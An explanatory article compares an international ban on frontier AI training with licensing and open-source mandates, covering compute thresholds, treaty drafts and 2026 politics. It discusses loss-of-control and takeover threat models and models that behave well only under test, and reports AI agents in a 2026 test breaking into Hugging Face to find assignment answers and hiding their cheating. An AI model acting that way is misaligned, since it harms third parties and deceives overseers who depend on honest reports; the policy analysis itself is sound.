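# International prohibition of frontier AI research compared with licensing and open-source mandates

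## What the three options are and how they differ

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Governments have three broad options for controlling it. An international prohibition is an agreement between states that forbids specified AI training or research, with stated exceptions. Licensing requires a developer to get official permission before it trains, deploys or releases a model. An open-source mandate legally requires a developer to release a model openly, so that anyone with enough hardware can run, study and change it.

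The three options are motivated by different worries. People who want a ban mostly fear that developers will build something they cannot control. Supporters of licensing tend to think that inspectors can identify the dangerous models and allow the rest. Supporters of open-source mandates don't want a few companies or governments to keep the technology to themselves. Many people share more than one of these worries, which is partly why the options are often combined.

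### How a company builds a frontier model

Researchers start work on a new model by training many small ones to compare designs, data mixtures and training methods, and they extrapolate from the results to a size they have not tried yet. They then begin the large training run, which uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The training program feeds the model an enormous body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and has it predict each token from the ones before. After every batch, the program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make its predictions slightly more accurate. The parameters' values at the end of training are the model's weights, which are stored as a very large file. Nearly all the company's spending on chips, electricity and data goes into producing this file, and someone who copies it has the model.

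Further training turns this raw predictor into a product. Staff train the model on examples of good answers, and on tasks such as coding where a program can score each attempt and reward success. They also train it to refuse some requests. In the last stage, deployment, the company runs the model on its own servers and sells access, uses it in-house, or publishes the weights. In practice the stages overlap, since developers use their current model to write code and run experiments for the next one.

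A government can step in at any of these points, but some are much easier to monitor than others. Small experiments need few chips and leave little trace outside the building, so controlling research means watching people and what they publish. The large training run is much harder to hide because it needs a great deal of hardware from a short list of suppliers. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), repeats an earlier description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A regulator can test a model before customers get it, though a rule that applies only to sales would not cover a model the company keeps for its own use. Release of the weights is the last point at which control is possible. *Untangling AI Openness*, a law review article (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma), notes that after publication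 a developer cannot patch the copies that others hold or enforce safeguards on them.

### Measuring a training run

"The most capable models at a given time" is a definition that moves every few months, and a law needs something it can measure. Most proposals use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For the standard design of language model there is a rule of thumb,

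C = 6ND

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. To process one token, the chips multiply each parameter by an input and add the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. They then have to work out how far each parameter contributed to the error, and this backward pass costs about twice as much again, so four more.

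Under the rule, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is six times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which treats general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP as carrying "systemic risk". It is below the 10²⁶ FLOP at which President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, since repealed, required developers to report to the government. Treaty drafts generally set lower thresholds than either, in one case 10²¹ FLOP.

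The rule is only approximate. Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, and for those N should count only the parameters in use at each step. The formula also leaves out experiments and further training, and Scholefield and colleagues report disagreement over whether a legal threshold should count compute used after the main run. This matters because a developer close to the threshold has a reason to shift work to stages that aren't counted.

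Compute is a proxy for capability, which is what regulators care about. The two tend to rise together, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, so a compute threshold works tolerably well as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. But algorithmic efficiency, the capability gained from a given amount of training compute, keeps improving, so a fixed threshold will let through increasingly capable models each year.

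### Closed, open-weight and open-source

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and customers send requests to its servers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. An open-source model comes with the weights, the code and enough information about the training data for others to study, modify and rebuild it.

People often confuse "open source" with "open weight", including people who write policy. Nobel and colleagues point out that the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan treats the two as the same thing. They prefer to assess the openness of each component of an AI system separately, including compute, data, source code, weights and the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes open-weight models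 as "open distribution" because users can download them and run them on their own machines but cannot see what went into them or why they behave as they do. The institute's standard for openness requires the code, the tools and either the training data or a thorough, auditable account of it.

An open-source mandate has to specify what developers must publish. If it covers only the weights, outsiders can use and alter a model but can't properly audit how it was made. A full open-source requirement would allow that audit, but it would also show every competitor how to build the model.

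### One model under each regime

A ban determines whether anyone may build a system, a licence determines who gives permission and on what terms, and an open-source mandate determines who may hold the system once it exists. Because they regulate different things, they don't fall on a single scale from strict to lax. For example, a mandate could place few limits on what companies build and still eliminate most of what they earn from it.

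Suppose a company wants to carry out the training run from the example above, at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An international prohibition with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure the campaign group PauseAI proposes, bars the company from starting the run. The weights never exist, so nobody has to decide who may hold them. The company can keep selling its existing models, unless the agreement covers those too. It may have to drop some experiments if the agreement also lists restricted research, which the parties forbid or control because it advances AI capabilities or makes cheating harder to detect. Under some drafts, an international laboratory could carry out the run instead.

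Under licensing, a company must apply to a regulator for permission. A framework that the Office of Sen. Blumenthal published in September 2023, for example, would require the developer to register its model with an independent oversight body, which could audit it, and to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. If the tests go badly, the regulator refuses the licence or asks for changes. Otherwise the company can sell access to the model, keep the weights secret and recover its costs. The timing of the application matters a lot, because a regulator can prevent a model from being built only if its approval is required before training. If it first sees the model just before release, staff may already have been using it for months and a thief could copy it.

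An open-source mandate on its own lets a company train a model without asking permission but requires it to publish the weights afterward. Other firms then host the model and undercut the developer's price, researchers study its internals, and before long somebody trains away its refusals. No later decision can bring the weights back. If the duty to publish begins only when a company first offers a model to customers, the company can keep its best system for internal use and never publish it.

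The combined proposal bans frontier development and requires developers to release all permitted models openly. With the limit still at 10²⁵ FLOP, the company's original training run is illegal. If it cut its plan to 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it could train the model without a licence but would have to release it openly. Closed commercial models, the main product of today's leading companies, would disappear, because every model would be either forbidden or public. The single threshold would have to be low enough both to stop dangerous systems from being built and to ensure that every model below it is safe even when anyone can modify it. The second condition looks harder to meet, since some models are tolerable only behind a company's safeguards.

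A government could also license the largest models and require open release of the rest, or ban one class of system and license everything below it. But some combinations conflict. Nobel and colleagues argue that California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safeguards after release that no open-weight frontier model could provide. A licence on such terms would in effect ban the open release of these models.

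### From the 2023 letter to December 2026

The public argument dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. Its signatories wanted a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), they were not seeking to halt all AI research or the use of systems already on the market.

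Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's account of a later debate among people who all thought AI dangerous, reports that the organisers could find no one to defend the letter's six-month pause. Some participants wanted to save the pause until just before dangerous systems arrived, when safety researchers would have better models to study. Others wanted a pause that lasted until a regulator was in place, a total stop, or no pause at all. The debate already contained much of the later policy argument. Participants broadly agreed that a workable pause would ban models above a certain size and leave smaller ones either unrestricted or subject to licensing by an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines.

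At a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a national or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023). Altman cited the UN's nuclear agency as a precedent, while Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, preferred the comparison with the Food and Drug Administration. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, disagreed with both and wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself (Associated Press, 2023). At least four senators, three Democrats and a Republican, backed the idea of a federal AI agency.

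The dispute over open release developed over the same period. In July 2023 Meta let the public download the weights of its Llama 2 model, and critics asked what would happen when much stronger models were released the same way. In the pause debate, the researcher Quintin Pope argued instead that the biggest danger was AI concentrating power, and that regulation should help small laboratories catch up with large ones. Since then the dispute has mostly been about whether developers *may* release weights. A law saying that they *must* would go further, and many defenders of open models have never asked for one. In 2026, for example, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies wrote to Washington to warn against "premature restrictions".

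As of December 2026, the United States is closest to licensing, although Congress has not passed a licensing law. In June President Donald Trump signed an order asking companies to share new models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release, according to Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models out of public access, and OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 until officials agreed to a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that this already amounts to licensing. The think tank is critical of the president, but the description seems fair. Six companies have separately made a voluntary pledge to the White House to hire external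 safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Three serious bills on frontier AI are before Congress, and one would set up full licensing, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Legislators in both the US and Britain have introduced bills to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. The American bill would also pause advanced development until a new regulator is running and commit the US to seeking international agreements, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, but he thinks it is too late to ask for a pause, as Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore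 proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*.

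## The case for an international ban

Most people who want an international ban reason from four claims:

1. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence built with present methods.
2. If developers lost control of one, nobody could undo the mistake.
3. Competition stops any company or country from holding back alone.
4. Governments can still enforce a halt, because training depends on scarce chips.

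The case for a ban depends on four premises, and anyone who rejects one of them has a reason to reject the ban. If developers could control a superintelligence, a ban would give up its benefits for little gain in safety. If the world could recover from a loss of control, governments could regulate AI as they regulate aircraft and improve the rules after each accident. A treaty would be unnecessary if companies could hold back voluntarily, and it would not work if anyone could train a superintelligence on a home computer.

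The best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. They wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Andrea Miotti founded and runs the campaign group ControlAI. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.

### Control

Engineers "grow" an AI system from data, as Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, puts it, and what comes out is opaque even to them. They can test what it does and add guardrails, but they can't explain how it works. Miotti cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that we understand maybe three percent of what goes on inside the models. (The essay appeared in Persuasion, the magazine that carries Francis Fukuyama's column, but Fukuyama did not write it.)

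Opacity matters because developers mostly train and test for behaviour. A model that shares its developers' aims and one that only behaves well during tests can give the same answers, and nobody can yet reliably tell them apart by looking inside. Developers tend to discover such a mistake in today's models when a model does something alarming. A superintelligence would presumably avoid doing that early. Miotti calls this "the ultimate principal-agent problem", after economists' term for the difficulty of hiring an agent whose work you can't check.

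There is already good evidence that companies have imperfect control of their current AI systems. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test run by OpenAI in the summer of 2026. A UN-backed scientific panel later warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". This is weaker evidence about superintelligence, and it can't establish that the problem of controlling AI has no solution.

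Supporters of a ban differ in how sure they are that superintelligence would be catastrophic. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of their book's online supplement, describe building it as "global suicide". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who also supports a ban, thinks it "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Either view can justify a ban, since even a moderate chance of extinction is bad enough, but the difference matters for whether countries would comply with the ban.

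### No second attempt

If an AI system can outwit the people trying to switch it off, they can't correct the fault and try again. Miotti argues that superintelligent systems could overpower a country's security institutions, and offers Anthropic's Mythos model as an early sign. According to Miotti, General Joshua Rudd, who heads the US National Security Agency, confirmed that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Mythos was under human direction, so the incident is evidence of the damage such a system could do, but little evidence of whether it would do so without being directed to.

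This claim has the least direct evidence, because nobody has yet lost control of a system more capable than humanity. It rests on an argument about what such a system could do. People who expect a series of smaller accidents first have some reason to think governments would learn from them. Miotti (2026) replies in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

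Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* disputes the claim more directly. It argues that the only real safeguard against a bad superintelligence is a good one, which could find and neutralise rogue systems much as antivirus software does. It also argues that a ban would leave the field to people who ignore bans, which is a serious point about enforcement. But the first argument assumes that somebody can build the good superintelligence, and supporters of a ban say nobody knows how to do that.

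### Competition

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Their testimony is some evidence of this pressure because they are the people who would have to slow down, although it is also convenient for a company's leaders to believe that their rivals leave them no choice.

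ControlAI's *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed whether its models were too dangerous. OpenAI had just announced that it could no longer rule out that one model's cyber capabilities were "critical", the most dangerous rating in its own safety framework. The timing looks bad, but one company's reorganisation can't show that voluntary restraint always fails.

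Governments face the same pressure as companies. Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, concludes that governments would have to stop the corporations and then make agreements to stop themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that governments would have reason to keep such agreements, because AI development is "a race to suicide" and no leader who understood this would want to win it. Even North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons, has not used them.

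A little arithmetic shows how much this answer depends on their confidence. Suppose a leader thinks that building superintelligence has a probability p of killing everyone. Let G be the value of winning and L the loss from extinction, both measured against leaving things as they are. Building looks worthwhile if

(1 − p)G > pL, or equivalently p < G / (G + L).

A leader who considers extinction ten times as bad as winning is good would build at any risk below 1/11, or about 9%. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a leader who sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, and they concede that such a leader might be reckless enough to try. They think the real odds are far worse. But a treaty has to hold given the odds leaders actually believe, and worried leaders may still be far from convinced.

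The formula also assumes that the status quo can continue. A leader who expects a rival to build the system anyway will accept a higher risk, because holding back no longer avoids the danger. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, describes developers as playing chicken and considers any treaty unstable, since the payoff from defecting could be tremendous if the resulting system were at least roughly aligned with human values. Manheim proposes a public agreement to punish defectors by more than they gained. Punishing someone who already controls a superintelligence would be difficult, although Manheim hopes the superintelligence itself would take note of the agreement.

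Yudkowsky and Soares rely on threats to deter leaders who remain unpersuaded. They want an alliance of major powers to warn that it would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a danger to its own survival, and would use military force if nothing else worked. They cite the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. Many people will find this the hardest part of the case to accept, but a ban would do little to stop a determined state if nobody were willing to enforce it.

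### Scarce chips

Computing hardware is much harder to copy or move across borders than software, which is why Aguirre compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia produces most of the leading designs. AI data centres use as much power as small cities, and Miotti notes that the Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using freely available satellite images.

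This makes a ban look feasible today, but perhaps not for long. Miotti thinks the resources needed for superintelligence could shrink within a few years until monitoring became impossible. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, a ControlAI essay by Leahy and Alfour, cites an example from the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Training GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost about $43,000, and training an equivalent now costs about $73, nearly a 600-fold fall. Since these figures are in dollars, the fall probably reflects cheaper chips as well as better algorithms, but both make it easier to train a model in secret.

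Supporters use the closing window as a reason to hurry, but it is also a problem for them. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that eighty years without superintelligence "might well be enough". If Miotti is right about the hardware, a ban that only monitored large data centres would be unlikely to last nearly that long. The ban would also have to restrict research into better algorithms, which is much harder to police and intrudes on many more people.

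### Two different bans

The advocates agree on most of this but propose different measures. ControlAI would ban superintelligence and leave today's AI on the market. Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on new American data centres, which they call unilateral disarmament, because companies could improve their algorithms or move abroad, and China would continue developing AI. They propose international agreements that take effect only after enough countries have joined, so that no country has to stop before the others. Aguirre argues that governments should prohibit the "runaway to superintelligence" but manage powerful general systems.

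MIRI wants to halt frontier development now. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk based on the institute's research, proposes an international body to enforce a ban on large-scale training and to restrict research, to allow time to work out how to build AI safely. Scher accepts that inspectors would struggle to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. Miotti's earlier plan, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), was closer to MIRI's position than to ControlAI's current one. It would have banned all AI development above an agreed amount of computing power.

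The narrow ban's great political advantage is that it requires much less of everyone. Its weakness is that nobody knows how far development can go before it produces superintelligence. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, which in this case would be too late. A careful government would therefore stop development some distance short of that point, making the narrow ban more like the broader one. Leahy and Alfour themselves go well beyond a ban on superintelligence, suggesting export controls on countries whose data centres exceed a certain size and sanctions on those that automate too much of their economy.

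### Support and opposition in 2026

In September, more than 70 British MPs and peers from several parties, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a bill banning superintelligence and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a global agreement. ControlAI published their letter. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). In the US, current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (Fortune, 2026). Support crosses party lines. Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, both called for a prohibition in 2025.

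The 1,171 company employees asked the US government to help develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Someone could sign that request and still oppose a ban, so the signatories can't be assumed to support one.

Polls find a public that is worried, but the results depend heavily on the question:

- A survey of 1,000 registered US voters found that 58% oppose companies building superintelligent AI and 61% think humans would keep little or no control over it, according to Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.
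- Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports majority support for the American bill.
- In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), eight in ten want humans to stay in control of AI.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for the pace of development. Only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down.

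CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans want to slow AI without stopping it, so the public seems closer to ControlAI's position than to MIRI's. Even that may overstate support for the campaigners. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% worried more about autonomous AI, but the case for a ban rests mainly on the latter. Support for independent safety standards, even if they slowed development, reached 86%, and a licensing system could satisfy most of those people.

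President Trump is the most important opponent of a ban. At the UN on 22 September, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He also compared the warnings about AI to those about climate change, according to Kovac's *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (2026). That week Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, as Aguirre notes, but that declaration is far from a treaty. Sam Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards, which is also well short of a ban.

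### Is it too early?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the best-known version of this objection on X in May 2024. He thought researchers needed some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before worrying about control. He compared worrying earlier to demanding urgent work in 1925 on controlling aircraft that could carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at near the speed of sound. Nobody could have made the turbojet safe before it was invented, and engineers later made jets very reliable through decades of improvement.

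The argument about timing is less convincing now than when it was made. Shantanu Jain, an OpenAI researcher commenting on *Pacing the Frontier*, describes AI that performs superhuman feats of software engineering and makes breakthroughs in mathematics. The statement itself reports that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, so the comparison with 1925 no longer holds. The argument about learning by building is stronger. Safety researchers do need systems to study, and a halt to frontier training would deny them the next ones. But aircraft engineers learned from crashes that killed hundreds of people at most. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence could kill everyone, researchers can't rely on learning from failures, and the disagreement is again about whether there would be a second attempt.

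### The cost of delay

AI may speed up medicine and science, and people will die waiting for treatments that a ban postpones. Supporters of a ban should count these deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths from its first day, which is a generous assumption, a ten-year ban would lead to 300 million preventable deaths, equal to a little under 4% of the roughly 8 billion people now alive. Counting only present people, the ban would be worth it if it cut the chance of extinction by about four percentage points. For an eighty-year ban, the deaths rise to 2.4 billion and the required cut to 30 points. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that even this ban is clearly worth it, but someone who puts the whole risk at 10% should want a much shorter one. Including future generations would favour the ban, since extinction would prevent them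 from existing.

The calculation also assumes there is no other way to get the benefits. Aguirre argues that we can build controllable AI tools that drive discovery and cure diseases, and Leahy and Alfour point to AlphaFold, which succeeded in biology without superintelligence. This reply works well for a ban on superintelligence alone, but less well for MIRI's halt, which would also block the next generation of ordinary general-purpose models, some of which would probably have been safe and useful.

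### Would a licence be enough?

Many people who accept the danger would rather regulate than prohibit. Townhall's *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), for example, recommends focusing on regulation and security. Miotti answers that testing before deployment is far from enough. A regulator can only judge a model with existing tests, so it can't tell whether a superintelligence is safe if nobody else can. The model may also be dangerous inside the company before anyone applies to release it.

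A strict enough licence would avoid both problems. Aguirre wants companies to guarantee, before development and again before release, that their systems are controllable. Aguirre also wants a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. If the ban's premises are right, no company could guarantee today that a superintelligence would be controllable, so the regulator would have to refuse every application. Within one country, this would amount to a ban that lasts until somebody works out how to control one. It would not stop a developer in a country that issues licences more freely, which is the main reason its supporters still need a treaty.

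## What a ban would forbid, exempt and eventually permit

No government has signed a treaty against superintelligence, but people have drafted several. The drafts differ on which training runs should be illegal and who could allow exceptions. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team. It gives the text of each article with a commentary and arms-control precedents. Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign it soon, and they call its numbers guesses.

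### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors cannot test whether a model meets this definition, so Scher and colleagues have the parties presume that any unauthorised training beyond the agreed compute limits was meant to build superintelligence. In practice, the ban therefore covers all unauthorised training above those limits.

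There are three tiers:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without reporting it.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval before starting, and inspectors can monitor the run.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.

To get approval in the middle tier, the developer's government has to show the treaty's technical body all the training code and data, with an estimate of the training FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, which makes it harder to introduce a new and more powerful method. If the model shows worrying abilities during training, the technical body can order a pause.

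Under the rule C = 6ND, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the developer would need the inspectors' approval. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same data takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than six times the legal maximum. The largest legal model trained on that much text would have about 11 billion parameters. Both examples match versions of Llama 3, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens and released for free in April 2024. A ban on these terms would forbid a company from training the larger version again from scratch.

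Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit this low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They argue that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and that better algorithms will get more out of each operation. They also note that arms treaties have often set limits below what countries already had. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, for example, required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. This is a reasonable way to set a limit if setting it too high could be fatal, but it means the ban would cover many models that nobody thinks are dangerous.

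The lower limit is meant to spare hobbyists and most university researchers. The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which together cost around $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. At full speed, those chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

The draft sets a separate limit for models that already exist. It counts any further training of them as post-training and forbids post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could limit how much people improve them. For a model with 70 billion parameters, 10²³ FLOP is enough for about 240 billion tokens of further training. This is ample for teaching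 it a company's documents or a new language, but it is less than 2% of the 15 trillion tokens in the example above.

The draft caps the compute for each run but doesn't clearly cap the total for a model. A developer might carry out ten legal runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP on the same model. Each run would need approval from inspectors, who could refuse the later ones, but a final text should make clear whether the total is capped.

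### Who could change the limits

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that the two countries lead the field, that no agreement would work without them, and that a small group can act quickly. Other countries could join the agreement, and the council could later add members. Taiwan, whose chip factories any ban would depend on, could declare itself bound by the agreement without signing it, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

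The Director-General, who heads the technical body, can change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

Deadlock under this arrangement would gradually loosen the ban, which its drafters may not want, because a fixed limit allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Suppose researchers discover a way to train a much more capable model with 10²⁴ FLOP. The Director-General lowers the limit, either the United States or China objects, and a month later the old limit returns.

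*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is easy to confuse with the MIRI draft. It has the same three FLOP limits and much of the same wording, but it distributes power differently. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency, in which every member state would have a vote on overall policy. The agency's council would have 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries, and nobody would have a veto. A request to train a medium-sized model would be approved automatically if the agency did not respond within 30 days, although the agency could extend that deadline.

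Under these rules, six countries could tighten the ban for the whole world by lowering its FLOP limit, even if both the US and China objected. The council can meet with ten members present, and if they fail to agree on a new limit within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides.

The book's version is fairer to smaller countries, but neither superpower seems likely to accept it. The MIRI draft has a better chance, but nearly 200 other governments would have to live under rules they can't change.

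### What would stay legal

Scher and colleagues want people to keep the AI they already have, so companies could go on running existing models. The technical body could also grant exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that the Director-General considers safe. An exception can allow a supervised training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or create a presumption that inspectors will approve a smaller one. In the MIRI draft, either the US or China could veto an exception, while the If Anyone Builds It treaty requires two-thirds of the council to vote for it.

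The exception for narrow models looks straightforward to apply to a system that only reads X-rays, but much harder to apply to a language model trained on the whole internet and then adapted to answer doctors' questions. That model can also handle chemistry and programming, and its developer has a strong incentive to call it medical. Inspectors with access to the training data could catch the obvious cases, but they would still have to decide how much general ability a medical model may have, and neither treaty contains a rule for this.

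The agreement would still allow much safety research. Researchers could study any existing model, including open-weight models far above the limit, and could apply for an exception to train new ones for evaluation. But the agreement would restrict research that advances general capabilities, which some safety work does as a side effect.

The exemption for existing models has held up least well. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governments need to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system. If a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, limits on training come too late, and governments would have to control how people use it, which is far more invasive. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the Hugging Face break-in of 2026 involved more than a thousand OpenAI agents, which were looking for the answers to their assignment and tried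 to hide their cheating. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, but a model that can automate AI research, which leading companies think may be close, could help its owner get around a limit on compute. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably need rules on running models that this draft doesn't contain.

### A simple cap, a joint laboratory or a conditional pause

Miotti's 2023 compute-cap treaty is simpler, with a single cap and no supervised tier below it. Its parties would also prepare emergency plans, protect whistleblowers and negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the cap. A short treaty is easier to explain and probably easier to sign, but it leaves the parties to settle later who is in charge, which may be the hardest question.

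In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Its member states would ban the development of advanced AI everywhere except in a single secure laboratory that they would jointly fund. They would share the benefits, and companies could continue to make narrow models.

The plan has an advantage over a plain ban because a country that gives up its own programme gets a share in the only one left, so it has less to gain by cheating. Safety researchers would also have new systems to study. But MAGIC doesn't help much if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, which is the first premise of the case for a ban. A consortium without competitors could go slowly, which is a major benefit, but it would still be trying to build what the ban exists to prevent. Having only one programme would also give thieves or coup plotters a single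 target.

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty that would permit development by default. Developers above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could halt development if it found the risks unacceptable. This is close to international licensing with an emergency stop, and it would initially require much less of governments than the MIRI draft.

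The disagreement is about whether anyone would halt development in time. Scher and colleagues argue that a plan to pause later may allow development to go too far, because nobody can predict when dangerous abilities will appear. They seem right about prediction, but their argument is less decisive politically, because governments that won't sign a ban today might sign a conditional treaty and build the systems that a ban would need.

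MIRI's route to its treaty relies on this. Its *Summary* proposes that the US and China first promise not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips within their own borders. They would then open secure channels between officials and notify each other before major training runs. They would agree to binding limits only after testing their verification methods together. The two approaches might therefore look quite similar for the first few years.

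### The Sanders-Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a proposed American law, so Congress could pass it without waiting for China. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced the text on 23 September. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also immediately pause work on "advanced" systems, which the sponsors define as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

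That is ten times the limit in the MIRI draft. The pause would not cover the 70-billion-parameter model in the example, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar stressed the bill would not pause all AI and expressed hope for medical breakthroughs.

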